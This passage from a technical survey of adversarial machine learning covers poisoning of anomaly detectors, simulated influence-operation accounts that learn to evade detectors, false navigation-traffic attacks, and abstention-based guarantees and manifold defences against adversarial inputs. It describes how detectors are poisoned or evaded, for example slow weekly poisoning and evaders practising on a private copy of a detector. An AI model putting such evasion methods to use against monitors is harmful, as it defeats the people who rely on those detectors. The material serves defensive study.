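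| Shift of the centre | Detector never forgets | Detector remembers 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,000 | 5,000 |

A detector that never drops old data points is much harder to shift, but it becomes less and less able to follow legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov examined several rules for choosing which old point to drop. The shift still grew linearly when the detector dropped the point most similar to the new one, a rule that had seemed likely to slow the attacker down. In simulations with many features, the attacker made faster progress against this rule than against a simpler one.

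The operator does better if the attacker controls only a share ν of the traffic. When the centre has moved by D radii, each attack point can push it a further 1/n of a radius, and each normal point pulls it back by D/n on average. These effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift cannot exceed ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 10% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.11 radii, and an attacker with half can move it by a full radius.

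This calculation assumes that the detector continues to accept all normal inputs. In fact some normal users fall outside the radius as the centre moves. The detector then stops learning from them, which weakens the pull back towards normal. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false-alarm rate. If it rises above δ, the operator restores a safe earlier version and switches off updating. The expected shift is then at most

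$$\frac{\nu + \delta(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\delta)} .$$

With ν = 10% and δ = 0.5%, this is 0.117 radii, only slightly more than before.

But small shifts can be enough. Kloft and Laskov tested the detector on 2,950 real web requests and on attacks from 20 classes. Most attacks lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the boundary. According to the formula, the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. When they simulated one attack predicted to need 15.2%, it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

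They argue that supplying so much traffic to a highly visible site would be very expensive. An attacker must send about 176,000 requests a day to account for 15% of the traffic at a site with a million legitimate daily requests. At a site with a thousand, 176 are enough, so the bound protects small sites much less.

Switching off updates also means that an attacker could try to make the detector go out of date by causing false alarms on purpose. Kloft and Laskov do not analyze attacks that aim at false alarms. Huang and colleagues describe a related attack that poisons a spam filter's training data so that the filter blocks legitimate mail and the user turns it off.

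### Slow poisoning and robust learning

Cleaning the data before each update does not necessarily help. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied the backbone-network detector from the first section's poisoning example. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which normal traffic varies most, and flags traffic that departs from them. Huang and colleagues recount a slower version of the attack, in which the operator retrains every week on the previous week's traffic after removing everything the detector flagged. The attacker starts with a little extra traffic and increases it by 1% to 15% each week. Whatever the detector fails to flag is treated as normal in the next round of training. With weekly increases of 5% or 15%, the miss rate rose significantly within a few weeks. Smaller increases took many weeks but were harder to notice.

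The defence, also called Antidote, measures variation by the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the data from their median, instead of the variance used in ordinary principal component analysis. A small minority of extreme values can inflate the variance but can barely move the median absolute deviation. Antidote also sets an alarm threshold that is less sensitive to outliers. According to Huang and colleagues, these changes substantially reduce the effect of outliers and let the detector reject poisoned data.

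Huang and colleagues describe a method for screening a spam filter's training data. It trains the filter with and without each candidate message, and discards the message if including it clearly increases errors on mail with known labels. The method rejected every message from the attack meant to block legitimate mail. It also changed the filter's ordinary performance, lowering the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 98% to 95% and raising the share of spam classified correctly from 80% to 87%. The method needs labelled examples, which operators of anomaly detectors often lack.

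Other detectors need their own analysis. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a dissertation, estimates the smallest number of poisoned samples an attacker would need against three of them, including the one-class support vector machine. In 2011 Huang and colleagues called secure retraining in general an open issue. It is difficult partly because operators need to remember attacks but forget old normal data. They can store the two separately, so that they keep every confirmed attack while old normal data expire. This helps against an evader who returns to an old tactic, but an attacker can still slowly poison the normal data.

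### Training against simulated influence operations

Two experiments from 2026 apply these ideas to opponents with many possible moves. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studies state-backed influence operations, in which networks of accounts pose as ordinary users to sway opinion. It uses 20 campaigns, 12 for training and 8 for testing, from an archive that Twitter published after removing the accounts.

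Their simulated accounts choose the emotion of each post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait, and a language model writes the text. The detector reads an account's history post by post. After each post it flags the account, passes it, or waits for more evidence, which carries a small penalty. The penalty for a miss is twice that for a false alarm.

Tian and Rizoiu set up ten games. In nine of them, the accounts start with behaviour copied from real campaigns, trained to attract engagement, or trained to evade a fixed detector. They then learn to pursue evasion, engagement or both, taking turns with the detector, which also learns. In the tenth, the accounts keep their copied behaviour. A player trained only against its opponent's current version can forget how to handle older ones, so each side sometimes trains against an earlier version to prevent cycles. Tian and Rizoiu then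 ranked the accounts by how often they escaped the detectors from all ten games, and trained one new detector on them in order from easiest to hardest to detect.

| Training of the detector | Missed adaptive accounts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 12 archived campaigns only | 43% | 12% |
| Games with accounts first trained to evade | 29% | 13% |
| Accounts from all ten games, random order | 22% | 11% |
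| Accounts from all ten games, easiest first | 15% | 10% |

Most of the improvement comes from the variety of opponents, and a smaller part from their order. But the last two detectors had trained on the accounts used in this test, so Tian and Rizoiu also trained new evaders against each finished detector for 100 updates. The best detector then missed between 18% and 23% of accounts, still fewer than its rivals missed. An evader trained for longer might do better.

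On real accounts from actors absent from the training data, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and both misses and false alarms lower the score. Training on the archived campaigns alone gave 0.62. An existing detector that combines language with the network of links between accounts scored 0.79, so the games added little over the best alternative on these accounts. The advantage was much larger on accounts first trained to evade detection, where the scores were 0.78 and 0.60.

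Accounts that pursued engagement became easier to catch as they trained, and a fixed detector's score against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92. They learned to send emotional retweets about a minute apart, as the archived campaigns had. An influence operation must reach an audience to be useful to its sponsor, so a model that considers only evasion overstates this opponent's strength. Accounts that pursued both engagement and evasion still kept much of their ability to evade.

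### Detecting false traffic data

Eghtesad and colleagues apply PSRO to navigation apps. The attacker adds false delays to the travel times that drivers' apps receive, so that drivers take worse routes. At each step, the detector uses the reported times to decide whether to raise an alarm, which ends the attack. The attacker tries to maximize total travel time. The detector is designed to keep it low and receives a fixed penalty for each false alarm. Like the game with rewards, this game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game.

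The experiments ran the game on two artificial road networks and a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 road segments. Both sides started with a strategy of doing nothing, and PSRO added a new attack and a new detector in each round. Against the final attacker, the final detector did 4%, 34% and 14% better on the three networks than the best alternative defence. The final attack was 19%, 11% and 22% more effective than the best alternative attack. The detector also did well against older attacks it had never trained on.

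These figures support training against an opponent who responds, but they do not establish a worst case, because the attacker is only as good as the reinforcement learning that produced it. Eghtesad and colleagues report that the procedure settled within a few rounds in practice, but a better attack that it never found may exist. They also varied the number of vehicles on each route by only 0.05%. Accidents and large public events change traffic far more than that, and anyone deploying the detector would need to know its false-alarm rate on such days.

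### The attackers who turn up

Researchers who study real attacks often find much simpler methods. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) in *Stealthy Porn* searched about four million images from social media and found more than 4,000 sexually explicit advertisements altered to get past automatic filters. The distortions and noise were plain to see. The advertisers needed viewers to recognise the content but had no reason to hide the alterations.

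Many attacks in the research literature rely on gradients, which show how a model's output responds to small changes in each part of the input. In the case studies in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), attackers used simpler tactics. Phishing pages, for example, showed blurred or cropped logos of the companies they imitated. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that security teams have given research on adversarial machine learning low priority because simple tactics already work, and that researchers should model what an attack costs.

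Something similar has happened with navigation systems. Eghtesad and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a cart full of phones, pulled slowly along a street, made Google Maps report heavy congestion and send drivers elsewhere. Huang and colleagues explain that attackers can stop at such methods because a real evader doesn't need the evasion that takes the least effort, only one that takes little enough. The evader also has to produce a working email or program, and many of the inputs that look best in a mathematical model don't correspond to anything that anyone could send.

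Detectors can fail even when opponents do not adapt to them. Tian and Rizoiu trained several kinds of detector on one state's archived campaigns and tested them on another's. Average F1 scores fell from 0.84–0.92 to 0.52–0.55, although nobody in the archive was responding to those detectors. One network linked to Russian military intelligence posted mostly original messages, with only 14% retweets. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a detector trained on 12 other campaigns missed 58% of the network's accounts. Against this operator, collecting more varied training examples may be more urgent than solving a game-theoretic model.

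As with faults, preparing for the worst case sacrifices detections if opponents never adapt. But an evader can defeat a deterministic rule that flags the first two of the four events without calculating anything. If they try a different event after each alarm, they will reach one that the rule doesn't flag after at most two alarms. The evidence that attackers use crude methods is therefore a reason to doubt models of tiny, precisely calculated changes, but a much weaker reason to doubt that attackers will find whatever the detector misses.

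Field studies also miss attackers who were never caught. Yuan and colleagues could count only the images their own detector found, and Tian and Rizoiu acknowledge that their archive contains only operations Twitter discovered. Skilled evaders are less likely to appear in either collection, so neither can show how common they are.

Cheap automation could make capable opponents more common. Eghtesad and colleagues trained their attackers and detectors on one workstation with a single graphics card, using free software with its default settings. Tian and Rizoiu's simulated accounts learned to evade detection without seeing the detector's scores. They saw only whether it was still monitoring them and its final decision. Neither experiment shows that criminals or governments use such methods, but expertise and computing power no longer look like the main obstacles.

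An evader still needs a detector to practise against. The simulated accounts could fail thousands of times with almost no consequence, but a real operation loses an account each time the platform flags and removes one. Failed attempts are a serious setback if new accounts are hard to obtain and the platform removes accounts quickly, but they hardly matter if the evader can run a copy of the detector privately.

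## Abstaining: guarantees when test inputs may be anything

An evader who can practise on a private copy of a detector will find whatever it wrongly accepts. The guarantees described so far limit what the evader can send, because without such limits no rule can promise to catch more than a share δ of attacks. Another approach allows any attack but changes what counts as a failure. A classifier either labels an input, for example as harmful or harmless, or abstains. An attack fails if the classifier labels the input correctly, even if nobody notices that the input is strange. Wrong labels therefore count as failures on every input, but abstentions count only on normal inputs.

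### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this idea into a definition called PQ learning. The learner receives n labelled inputs drawn from P and n unlabelled inputs drawn from Q. Here Q is the distribution of everything that arrives once the classifier is in use, including any normal inputs. A true rule, which the learner doesn't know, determines the label of every input and belongs to a known class of rules. The learner chooses a classifier and a region in which to abstain. It succeeds at level e if

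$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{abstain on } x] \;+\; \Pr_{x\sim Q}[\text{label } x \text{ wrongly}] \;\le\; e ,$$

and it must do so with high probability for every P, every Q and every true rule in the class. The first term is a false-alarm rate.

The formula omits abstentions on Q because no learner can limit them in general. If the new inputs look nothing like the training data, the learner may have to abstain on all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the abstention rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. If that distance is 0.10, a learner that abstains on 1% of normal inputs abstains on at most 11% of new ones.

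One simple example is a rule that labels a number 1 if it lies in some interval and 0 otherwise. If the training data contain some 1s, each end of the interval lies between an outermost 1 and the nearest 0 beyond it. A learner that abstains in those two gaps never makes a mistake.

The harder case is a training set with only 0s, as when a filter has never seen an illegal image. The interval may still exist in a gap between two neighbouring training examples, and the learner can't tell which gap. The learner can abstain in every gap that contains more than k unlabelled inputs and label everything else 0. This avoids abstaining in every gap, which would mean abstaining almost everywhere. Since the interval fits inside a single gap, it causes at most k errors.

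With 10,000 inputs of each kind and k = 100, at most 1% of the new inputs get a wrong label. No more than 99 gaps can hold over 100 new inputs each. An average gap contains one ten-thousandth of normal data, so abstaining in 99 average gaps means abstaining on about 1% of normal inputs. If an attacker concentrates inputs in the largest gaps, that share rises to about 5.5%.

A learner that can't see the unlabelled test inputs must decide where to abstain before it knows where they will fall. An attacker who finds one input that the learner mislabels can then send it repeatedly. A learner that sees the test inputs can detect this, because thousands of them fall where normal data almost never do.

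### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this to any class with a finite VC dimension d:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled inputs. Since the true rule is in the class, h can fit them perfectly.
2. Search the class for a rule that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. Abstain wherever the two rules disagree.
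4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the new inputs that remain, until no rule disagrees with h on more than a share e of all the new inputs.

Each round removes more than a share e of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/e rounds. When the search stops, h makes few errors on the remaining inputs. The true rule is one of the candidates in step 2 and agrees with h on the training data, so the search would have continued if the two still disagreed on too many new inputs. Rejectron rarely abstains on normal inputs because it never abstains on a training input, and a region of this kind that contains none of n draws from P probably has little probability under P.

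Step 2 needs only an ordinary training routine. The learner builds an artificial dataset in which each training input appears n + 1 times with the label h gives it, and each remaining new input appears once with the opposite label. The rule with the fewest errors on this dataset is the one step 2 requires.

With a million inputs of each kind and d = 10, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that Rejectron abstains on at most 3.4% of normal inputs and mislabels at most 6.8% of new ones. With 10,000 of each kind, the limits are 29% and 57%, which are too loose to be much use. Apart from a logarithmic factor, both limits shrink like √(d/n), so halving them takes about four times as much data. When P and Q are the same, the error of ordinary learning shrinks roughly like d/n, so halving it takes only about twice as much.

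No learner can avoid this in general, because for every d there are a class, a P and a Q for which the expected sum of errors and abstentions is at least a constant times √(d/n), however many unlabelled inputs the learner has. The interval example shows why the bound contains a square root. If the learner allows k errors in n inputs, a share of k/n, it abstains in up to n/k gaps, which contain roughly a share 1/k of normal data. The two shares are equal when k is √n, and each is then about 1/√n.

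A version of the guarantee covers a white-box attacker who knows the training data, the classifier, the algorithm and a fresh batch of normal inputs, and who can replace as many of those inputs as they like. For the same million inputs and d = 10, errors on the altered batch and abstentions on the original one are each at most about 2%. Rejectron does not randomise, so the attacker can work out in advance where it will abstain on any batch. This doesn't help them, because Rejectron chooses where to abstain after receiving the batch, whereas the detector in the Stackelberg games had to commit first.

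In exchange, Rejectron needs a large batch of inputs before it decides. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running an image filter once a day and removing offensive images afterwards, but a bank can't wait a day to screen payments.

### An experiment with letters

The experiments use a simpler method. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and prepared two test sets of 48,000 images. Half of each test set was new images of lower-case letters. In the first set, the other half simulated a spammer's attack. For each letter, the attacker took one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. In the second set, the other half was capital letters.

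SelectiveNet, an existing method that uses only training data to learn when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals and 77% on the set with copies. The 77% must be the error rate on the copies alone, because SelectiveNet made almost no errors on normal letters. The simpler method is a single round of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that needs no labels. It trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images and abstains on images that this classifier assigns to the test set with high confidence. With a suitable cut-off, it made few errors on the test sets and rarely abstained on normal letters.

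An attack made of thousands of nearly identical images is very conspicuous, and this attacker did not try to fool the second classifier. The theorem probably gives no useful guarantee for the neural network in the test, because such networks tend to have a VC dimension too large for 56,000 examples. Still, the experiment shows that a method can fail completely if it does not use the new inputs.

### One input at a time

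*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) considers inputs that arrive one at a time instead of in a batch. In each of T rounds, the attacker either lets through a fresh draw from P or injects an input of their own, with no limit on the number of injections. The learner gives a label or abstains and then sees the true label, but never finds out whether the input was injected. As before, mistakes count in every round, but abstentions count only in rounds without an injection.

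Threshold rules, the simplest class, show why the learner needs to be able to abstain. A threshold rule labels a number 1 if it is at or above a cut-off and 0 otherwise. The class has VC dimension 1, because no threshold can label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. If all inputs come from P, a learner that always answers makes only about log T mistakes. But an attacker can keep choosing the midpoint of the interval in which the cut-off may still lie. If the cut-off is random, each label is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the learner is wrong about half the time for as long as the stream lasts.

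The Littlestone dimension measures how long an attacker can keep this up. It is the largest number of questions the attacker can ask, choosing each based on the earlier answers, such that every possible sequence of answers fits some rule in the class. The VC dimension is the same count when the attacker must fix all the questions in advance. Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension because an interval can always be halved again.

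A learner that abstains whenever the label is undecided makes no mistakes and rarely abstains on normal inputs. After n normal inputs, the latest one can be undecided only if it is the closest to the cut-off on its side. At most two of the n inputs are, and every order of arrival is equally likely, so the probability that the latest is undecided is at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, this adds up to at most about 28 abstentions on average. Injected inputs arrive with correct labels, so they can only narrow the undecided interval.

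For most classes this learner is too cautious. If the rule is an interval and every label so far has been 0, the interval could contain any new input, so the learner would abstain on all of them. It would do better to answer 0 until it sees its first 1. It would then have made one mistake and have only two cut-offs left to find. In general, a learner should risk a mistake when the mistake would give it a lot of information.

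### When the learner knows P

If the learner knows P, it can calculate how much it would learn from a mistake. Let V be the set of rules the learner has not yet ruled out, and let ρₖ(V) be the probability that V shatters k fresh draws from P, meaning that its rules can label them in every possible way. Goel and colleagues track ρₖ(V) for one value of k at a time, from d downwards. They prove a limit of d² log T mistakes and 6d expected abstentions on normal inputs, and conjecture that the number of mistakes need only grow in proportion to d.

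Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved the conjecture by combining all the values of k in one quantity, the weighted shattering potential:

$$\Theta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V) .$$

The designer chooses β, and ρ₀ is 1 as long as some rule remains. For each new input, the learner computes the potential of the rules in V that label it 0 and of those that label it 1. It abstains if both exceed three quarters of Θ(V), and otherwise predicts the label with the larger potential. After a mistake, it discards the rules that gave the wrong label.

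For thresholds with P uniform between 0 and 1, the potential is 1 + β times the length of the undecided interval. With β equal to one million, the learner never abstains while that interval is longer than a millionth. Each input inside the interval splits it in two, and the learner answers as if the cut-off lies in the longer part, so each mistake at least halves the interval. After about 20 mistakes the interval is shorter than a millionth, and normal inputs almost never fall inside it. The cautious learner made no mistakes but abstained about 28 times.

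The limit on mistakes follows from the potential's range. It starts at (1+β)ᵈ or less, and it never falls below 1 because the true rule always remains. Each mistake multiplies it by 3/4 or less, so

$$\text{mistakes} \;\le\; \frac{d\,\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)} .$$

To limit abstentions, we split V by the label its rules give to a new input x. If both parts can label some k points in every way, then V can label those k points and x together in every way. The potentials of the two parts therefore sum to at most Θ(V) plus an extra term, which counts only sets of draws that V can shatter together with x. The learner abstains only if this sum exceeds 1.5 Θ(V), which requires the extra term to exceed Θ(V)/2. A normal x is one more draw from P, and a set of k + 1 draws has β times the weight of a set of k, so the extra term averages at most Θ(V)/β and exceeds Θ(V)/2 with probability at most 2/β.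 Over the whole stream, the learner abstains on at most 2T/β normal inputs on average.

For d = 10 and T = β = one million, this allows 480 mistakes and two expected abstentions on normal inputs. Goel and colleagues' limits would be about 1,400 and 60. The limit of 480 mistakes holds in every run, even if the attacker reacts to everything the learner does and injects nearly all the inputs.

Knowing P is a strong assumption, though. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, point out that the learner needs exact answers to questions about P. The obvious way to get these answers by sampling would take a number of samples that grows like T raised to a power proportional to d.

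### When the learner doesn't know P

Edelman and Goel also prove that a learner that doesn't know P must do much worse on some classes, even if the VC dimension is 1. In one example, T = 1,000,000 rounds are split into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block draws on its own set of 1,000 possible inputs, exactly one of which has the label 1. One block, chosen at random, is normal, and the attacker injects all the others. Until the input labelled 1 turns up, answering 0 is wrong about once in 1,000 rounds. Abstaining is no better, because it counts as an error only in the normal block, and the chance that the current block is normal is also 1 in 1,000. Either choice adds about a thousandth of an error per round on average, so the expected total is on the order of 1,000, or √T. A learner that knew P would recognise the normal block and could abstain without penalty in the rest.

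Goel and colleagues had already achieved total error within a logarithmic factor of √T for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class with finite VC dimension d, provided the attacker fixes the injections in advance. Mistakes and abstentions both grow roughly like T^(3/4). Under the same condition, Blanchard and colleagues reduced the total to the order of √(dT) and proved that no learner can improve on this for every class. A learner can also trade one error for the other, with mistakes of order T^α and abstentions of order dT^(1−α) for any 0 ≤ α < 1.

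The learner can't estimate ρₖ from a history that an attacker has contaminated. A natural estimate of ρ₁ is the share of past inputs whose labels can't be determined from the other past labels. An attacker can push this share towards zero by injecting thousands of copies of one old input. Each copy's label can be determined from the others, so the share falls even though the learner has learned nothing new.

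Blanchard and colleagues replace the share with a weighted count. They count all sets of past inputs whose labels could still vary freely given every other label, and weight a set of k inputs by βᵏ. The copies add nothing to this count, and a longer history alone doesn't shrink it. The count also doesn't depend on the order of arrival, which lets them limit abstentions. Among the normal inputs so far, only a number of order d/β would each make the learner abstain if it came last. Since the normal inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the i-th one triggers an abstention is of order d/(βi). This count leaves an extra logarithm in the limit on total abstentions, which Blanchard and colleagues remove by giving older inputs more weight.

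The constants are large. For d = 10 and a million rounds, √(dT) is about 3,200, but with β set to √(d/T), the limits for the simple count are about 10,900 mistakes and 39,000 abstentions on normal inputs, together up to 5% of the stream. If the learner knew P, the limits would be 480 mistakes and 2 such abstentions.

The results are weaker for an evader who fixes nothing in advance and adjusts after watching the detector. Goel and colleagues' bounds for VC dimension 1 and for rectangles still hold, and Edelman and Goel prove a bound of about T^(2/3) over T rounds for rules that divide a plane with a straight line. For linear rules with p features, Blanchard and colleagues' limit on mistakes includes a term of order p⁵ log⁵ T. With two features and a million rounds, that term is about 16 million before any constant factor, which is more than the number of rounds. Nobody knows whether every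 class with a finite VC dimension is learnable against an attacker who adapts.

### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees assume that the input alone determines its label. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that this holds for illegal images, since under US law an image's legality depends only on the image itself. It fails for El-Yaniv and Nisenson's intruder, who gets into an account by behaving like its owner. The same behaviour is harmless from the owner but harmful from the intruder, so no rule can label both correctly, and abstaining would lock out the owner too. Abstention therefore allows guarantees against arbitrary inputs only where perfect imitation of normal use does no harm.

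The true rule must also belong to the class the learner searches, and even small departures from this weaken the guarantees considerably. Suppose the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of inputs under both P and Q. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can then keep the sum of the error and abstention rates below about 3.5%. Their guarantees for Rejectron are much weaker, allowing up to 30% errors and 57% abstentions even with unlimited data.

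Newer methods also amplify this kind of error. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Patel, Klivans and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer choose the abstention rate, but the error bound is then proportional to the mismatch divided by that rate. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), the error bound multiplies errors on the training data by a factor greater than 1. For streams, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects some inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' proofs and extends the approach to labels with random errors, but so far only for thresholds.

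The stream results also need true labels as feedback. Blanchard and colleagues give an example in which these arrive automatically. A processor either guesses which branch a program will take and starts work on it, or waits. The program soon evaluates the condition, which shows the correct branch. Security teams, however, may never discover an intrusion that they labelled harmless. Blanchard and colleagues do allow the label to stay hidden after an abstention, which weakens the guarantees only slightly, but the learner must still find out about every mistake. PQ learning needs labels only for the training data. An operator can't measure everything that matters in either setting. Heinzler notes that a learner in a stream never discovers how many of its abstentions fell on normal inputs.

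Most of these results don't account for computing time. Calculating the shattering potential typically takes time exponential in d. Rejectron is fast if the designer has a fast way to find the rule with the fewest errors on any dataset, but many classes have no such method. Letting the learner reject the whole batch of new inputs, instead of choosing among them, does not make the task fundamentally easier when P and Q are unrestricted, because Patel and colleagues prove that such a learner can be converted into a PQ learner.

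The last assumption is that abstaining on an abnormal input carries no penalty. That is reasonable if the system can block whatever it doesn't recognise, or hand it to a slower process with spare capacity. If people have to review every abstention, an attacker can overwhelm them with strange inputs without causing anything these definitions count as a mistake or false alarm. Blanchard and colleagues mention work by Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade in which every abstention carries a fixed penalty. Abstentions may also affect some normal users more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning for tasks such as classifying gender from photographs, where a system trained mostly on light-skinned faces might decline to classify many other faces.

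## Are adversarial examples outliers from the data manifold?

A classifier that abstains has to recognise which inputs to refuse. The learners described so far do this with a batch of test inputs or a stream of true labels, but many systems have neither. Researchers who defend image classifiers have often assumed instead that natural inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface, the data manifold, within the much larger space of possible inputs. If adversarial examples lie away from that surface, a detector can catch them without knowing how the attacker made them.

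### The argument

Researchers who study adversarial examples usually limit the change to a perturbation radius ε, the largest distance the attacker may move the input. For small images, a common choice lets every pixel change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, which people hardly notice.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and almost any list chosen at random looks like static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of this space because neighbouring pixels depend on one another and objects have regular shapes. The argument for outlier detection goes as follows:

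1. Natural inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface.
2. Adversarial examples lie away from it.
3. A detector can measure how far away an input lies.
4. A detector that flags distant inputs therefore stops adversarial examples.

Step 4 does not follow if the attacker knows about the detector. It also requires that no input close to the surface would serve the attacker's purpose.

The evidence for premise 1 is fairly good. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, trained classifiers on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. A classifier given only the 25 or so combinations of pixels along which the digits vary most still reached 97% accuracy. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated that ImageNet photographs, which have about 150,000 values each, vary in only 26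 to 43 independent ways.

Nobody has an exact description of the data manifold, so every defence replaces it with something a computer can calculate, such as a fitted density or a trained image generator. Any faults in the substitute become faults in the defence. For example, density depends on how the data are encoded.

### Scores for distance from the surface

Reuben Feinman and colleagues measured density in the last hidden layer of a neural network, where inputs with similar content tend to have similar values. Let φ(x) be the list of these values, called features, for input x. If the network assigns x the label t, and X_t is the set of training inputs with that label, the score is

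$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where σ sets how quickly a training input stops counting as a neighbour. The detector flags x if K(x) is below a threshold. An altered image that the network labels "truck" should get a low score if its features are unlike those of real trucks.

Xingjun Ma and colleagues instead estimated the local dimension of the data around an input from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Suppose normal data are spread evenly over a flat two-dimensional sheet. For a point on the sheet, doubling the search radius quadruples the number of neighbours, so the estimated dimension is ln 4/ln 2 = 2. For a point one unit above the sheet, increasing the radius from only 1.031 to 1.118 quadruples the number, so the estimate is ln 4/ln(1.118/1.031), or about 17. A high local dimension therefore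 suggests that an input lies off the data manifold.

A third score, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced for this purpose, uses the Mahalanobis distance. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, describe the general form. The designer calculates the mean feature vector μ_k and the covariance matrix Σ_k of each class k, and scores an input by its distance from the nearest class:

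$$d(x) = \min_k\ (\varphi(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_k).$$

The inverse covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal data vary little. If two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, moving one unit away from the mean adds 0.01 to the score along the first and 100 along the second. Lee's version uses one covariance matrix for all classes. The 2026 framework estimates the means and matrices with methods that tolerate some contaminated training data.

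Tests on batches look for smaller differences. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a window of recent queries with a reference set of clean images. It repeatedly shuffles the two sets together to measure how large a difference chance alone produces, which controls the false-alarm rate. An older test that compares average features caught 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, but only 59% of batches of 20. The *USAD* test compares how widely the features spread and how they respond to added noise, and it caught almost every batch of 10 at a radius of 4/255. Zhou and colleagues report that it also withstood an attack designed against it. However, a harmless change in what users send can also set it off, because it tests whether the queries differ from the reference set.

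### Moving inputs back to the surface

Other defences try to repair the input. MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen proposed in 2017, uses autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on normal images reconstructs them well and should do worse on anything else. MagNet rejects inputs with a large reconstruction error and passes the reconstructions of the rest to the classifier, in the hope that compression removes small alterations.

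Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generator G that turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic image. For an input image x, it searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and classifies G(z) in place of x. Whatever the attacker sends, the classifier therefore receives only images that G can produce.

DiffPure (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. The defence first mixes the input with random noise z:

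$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z ,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. The added noise should drown out the attacker's changes, while the model restores what natural images have in common. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, explain the difficulty of choosing t. With too little noise the attacker's changes survive, and with too much the model may lose the details that identify the object, or even reconstruct a different one.

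Purification methods do not usually recover the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to small changes and finds that they mostly smooth the attacker's changes into a consistent direction. The term "projection" therefore describes the aim of these methods better than their effect.

### Errors on the surface

The natural inputs that a classifier gets wrong lie on the data manifold. Carlini and Wagner's network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was 91.5% accurate, so it misclassified about one natural test image in twelve. An attacker who needs only an image that the network misclassifies can send one of these unaltered. The simulated spammer in Goldwasser and colleagues' experiment with letters did nearly that, by copying natural images that the classifier got wrong.

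In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied a classification problem where the data manifold is known exactly. One class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million random test points, but a search confined to the spheres found errors on both.

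No density score can detect these errors, because every point on the sphere has the same density. The errors are also close to ordinary points. Gilmer and colleagues prove that, for a given error rate, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single spherical cap. On the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, this distance is at most about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%. Even for an error rate of one in a million, it is at most about 0.21, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

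Stutz, Hein and Schiele found similar errors for real images, whose surfaces are not spheres, in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019). They used trained generators to approximate the surfaces for handwritten characters, clothing and faces, and made an artificial set of letters whose surface they knew. Ordinary adversarial examples left the surface, as premise 2 says. They also found adversarial examples when they searched only on the surface. They regard these as ordinary generalisation errors, and training on them made the classifiers more accurate on new natural images.

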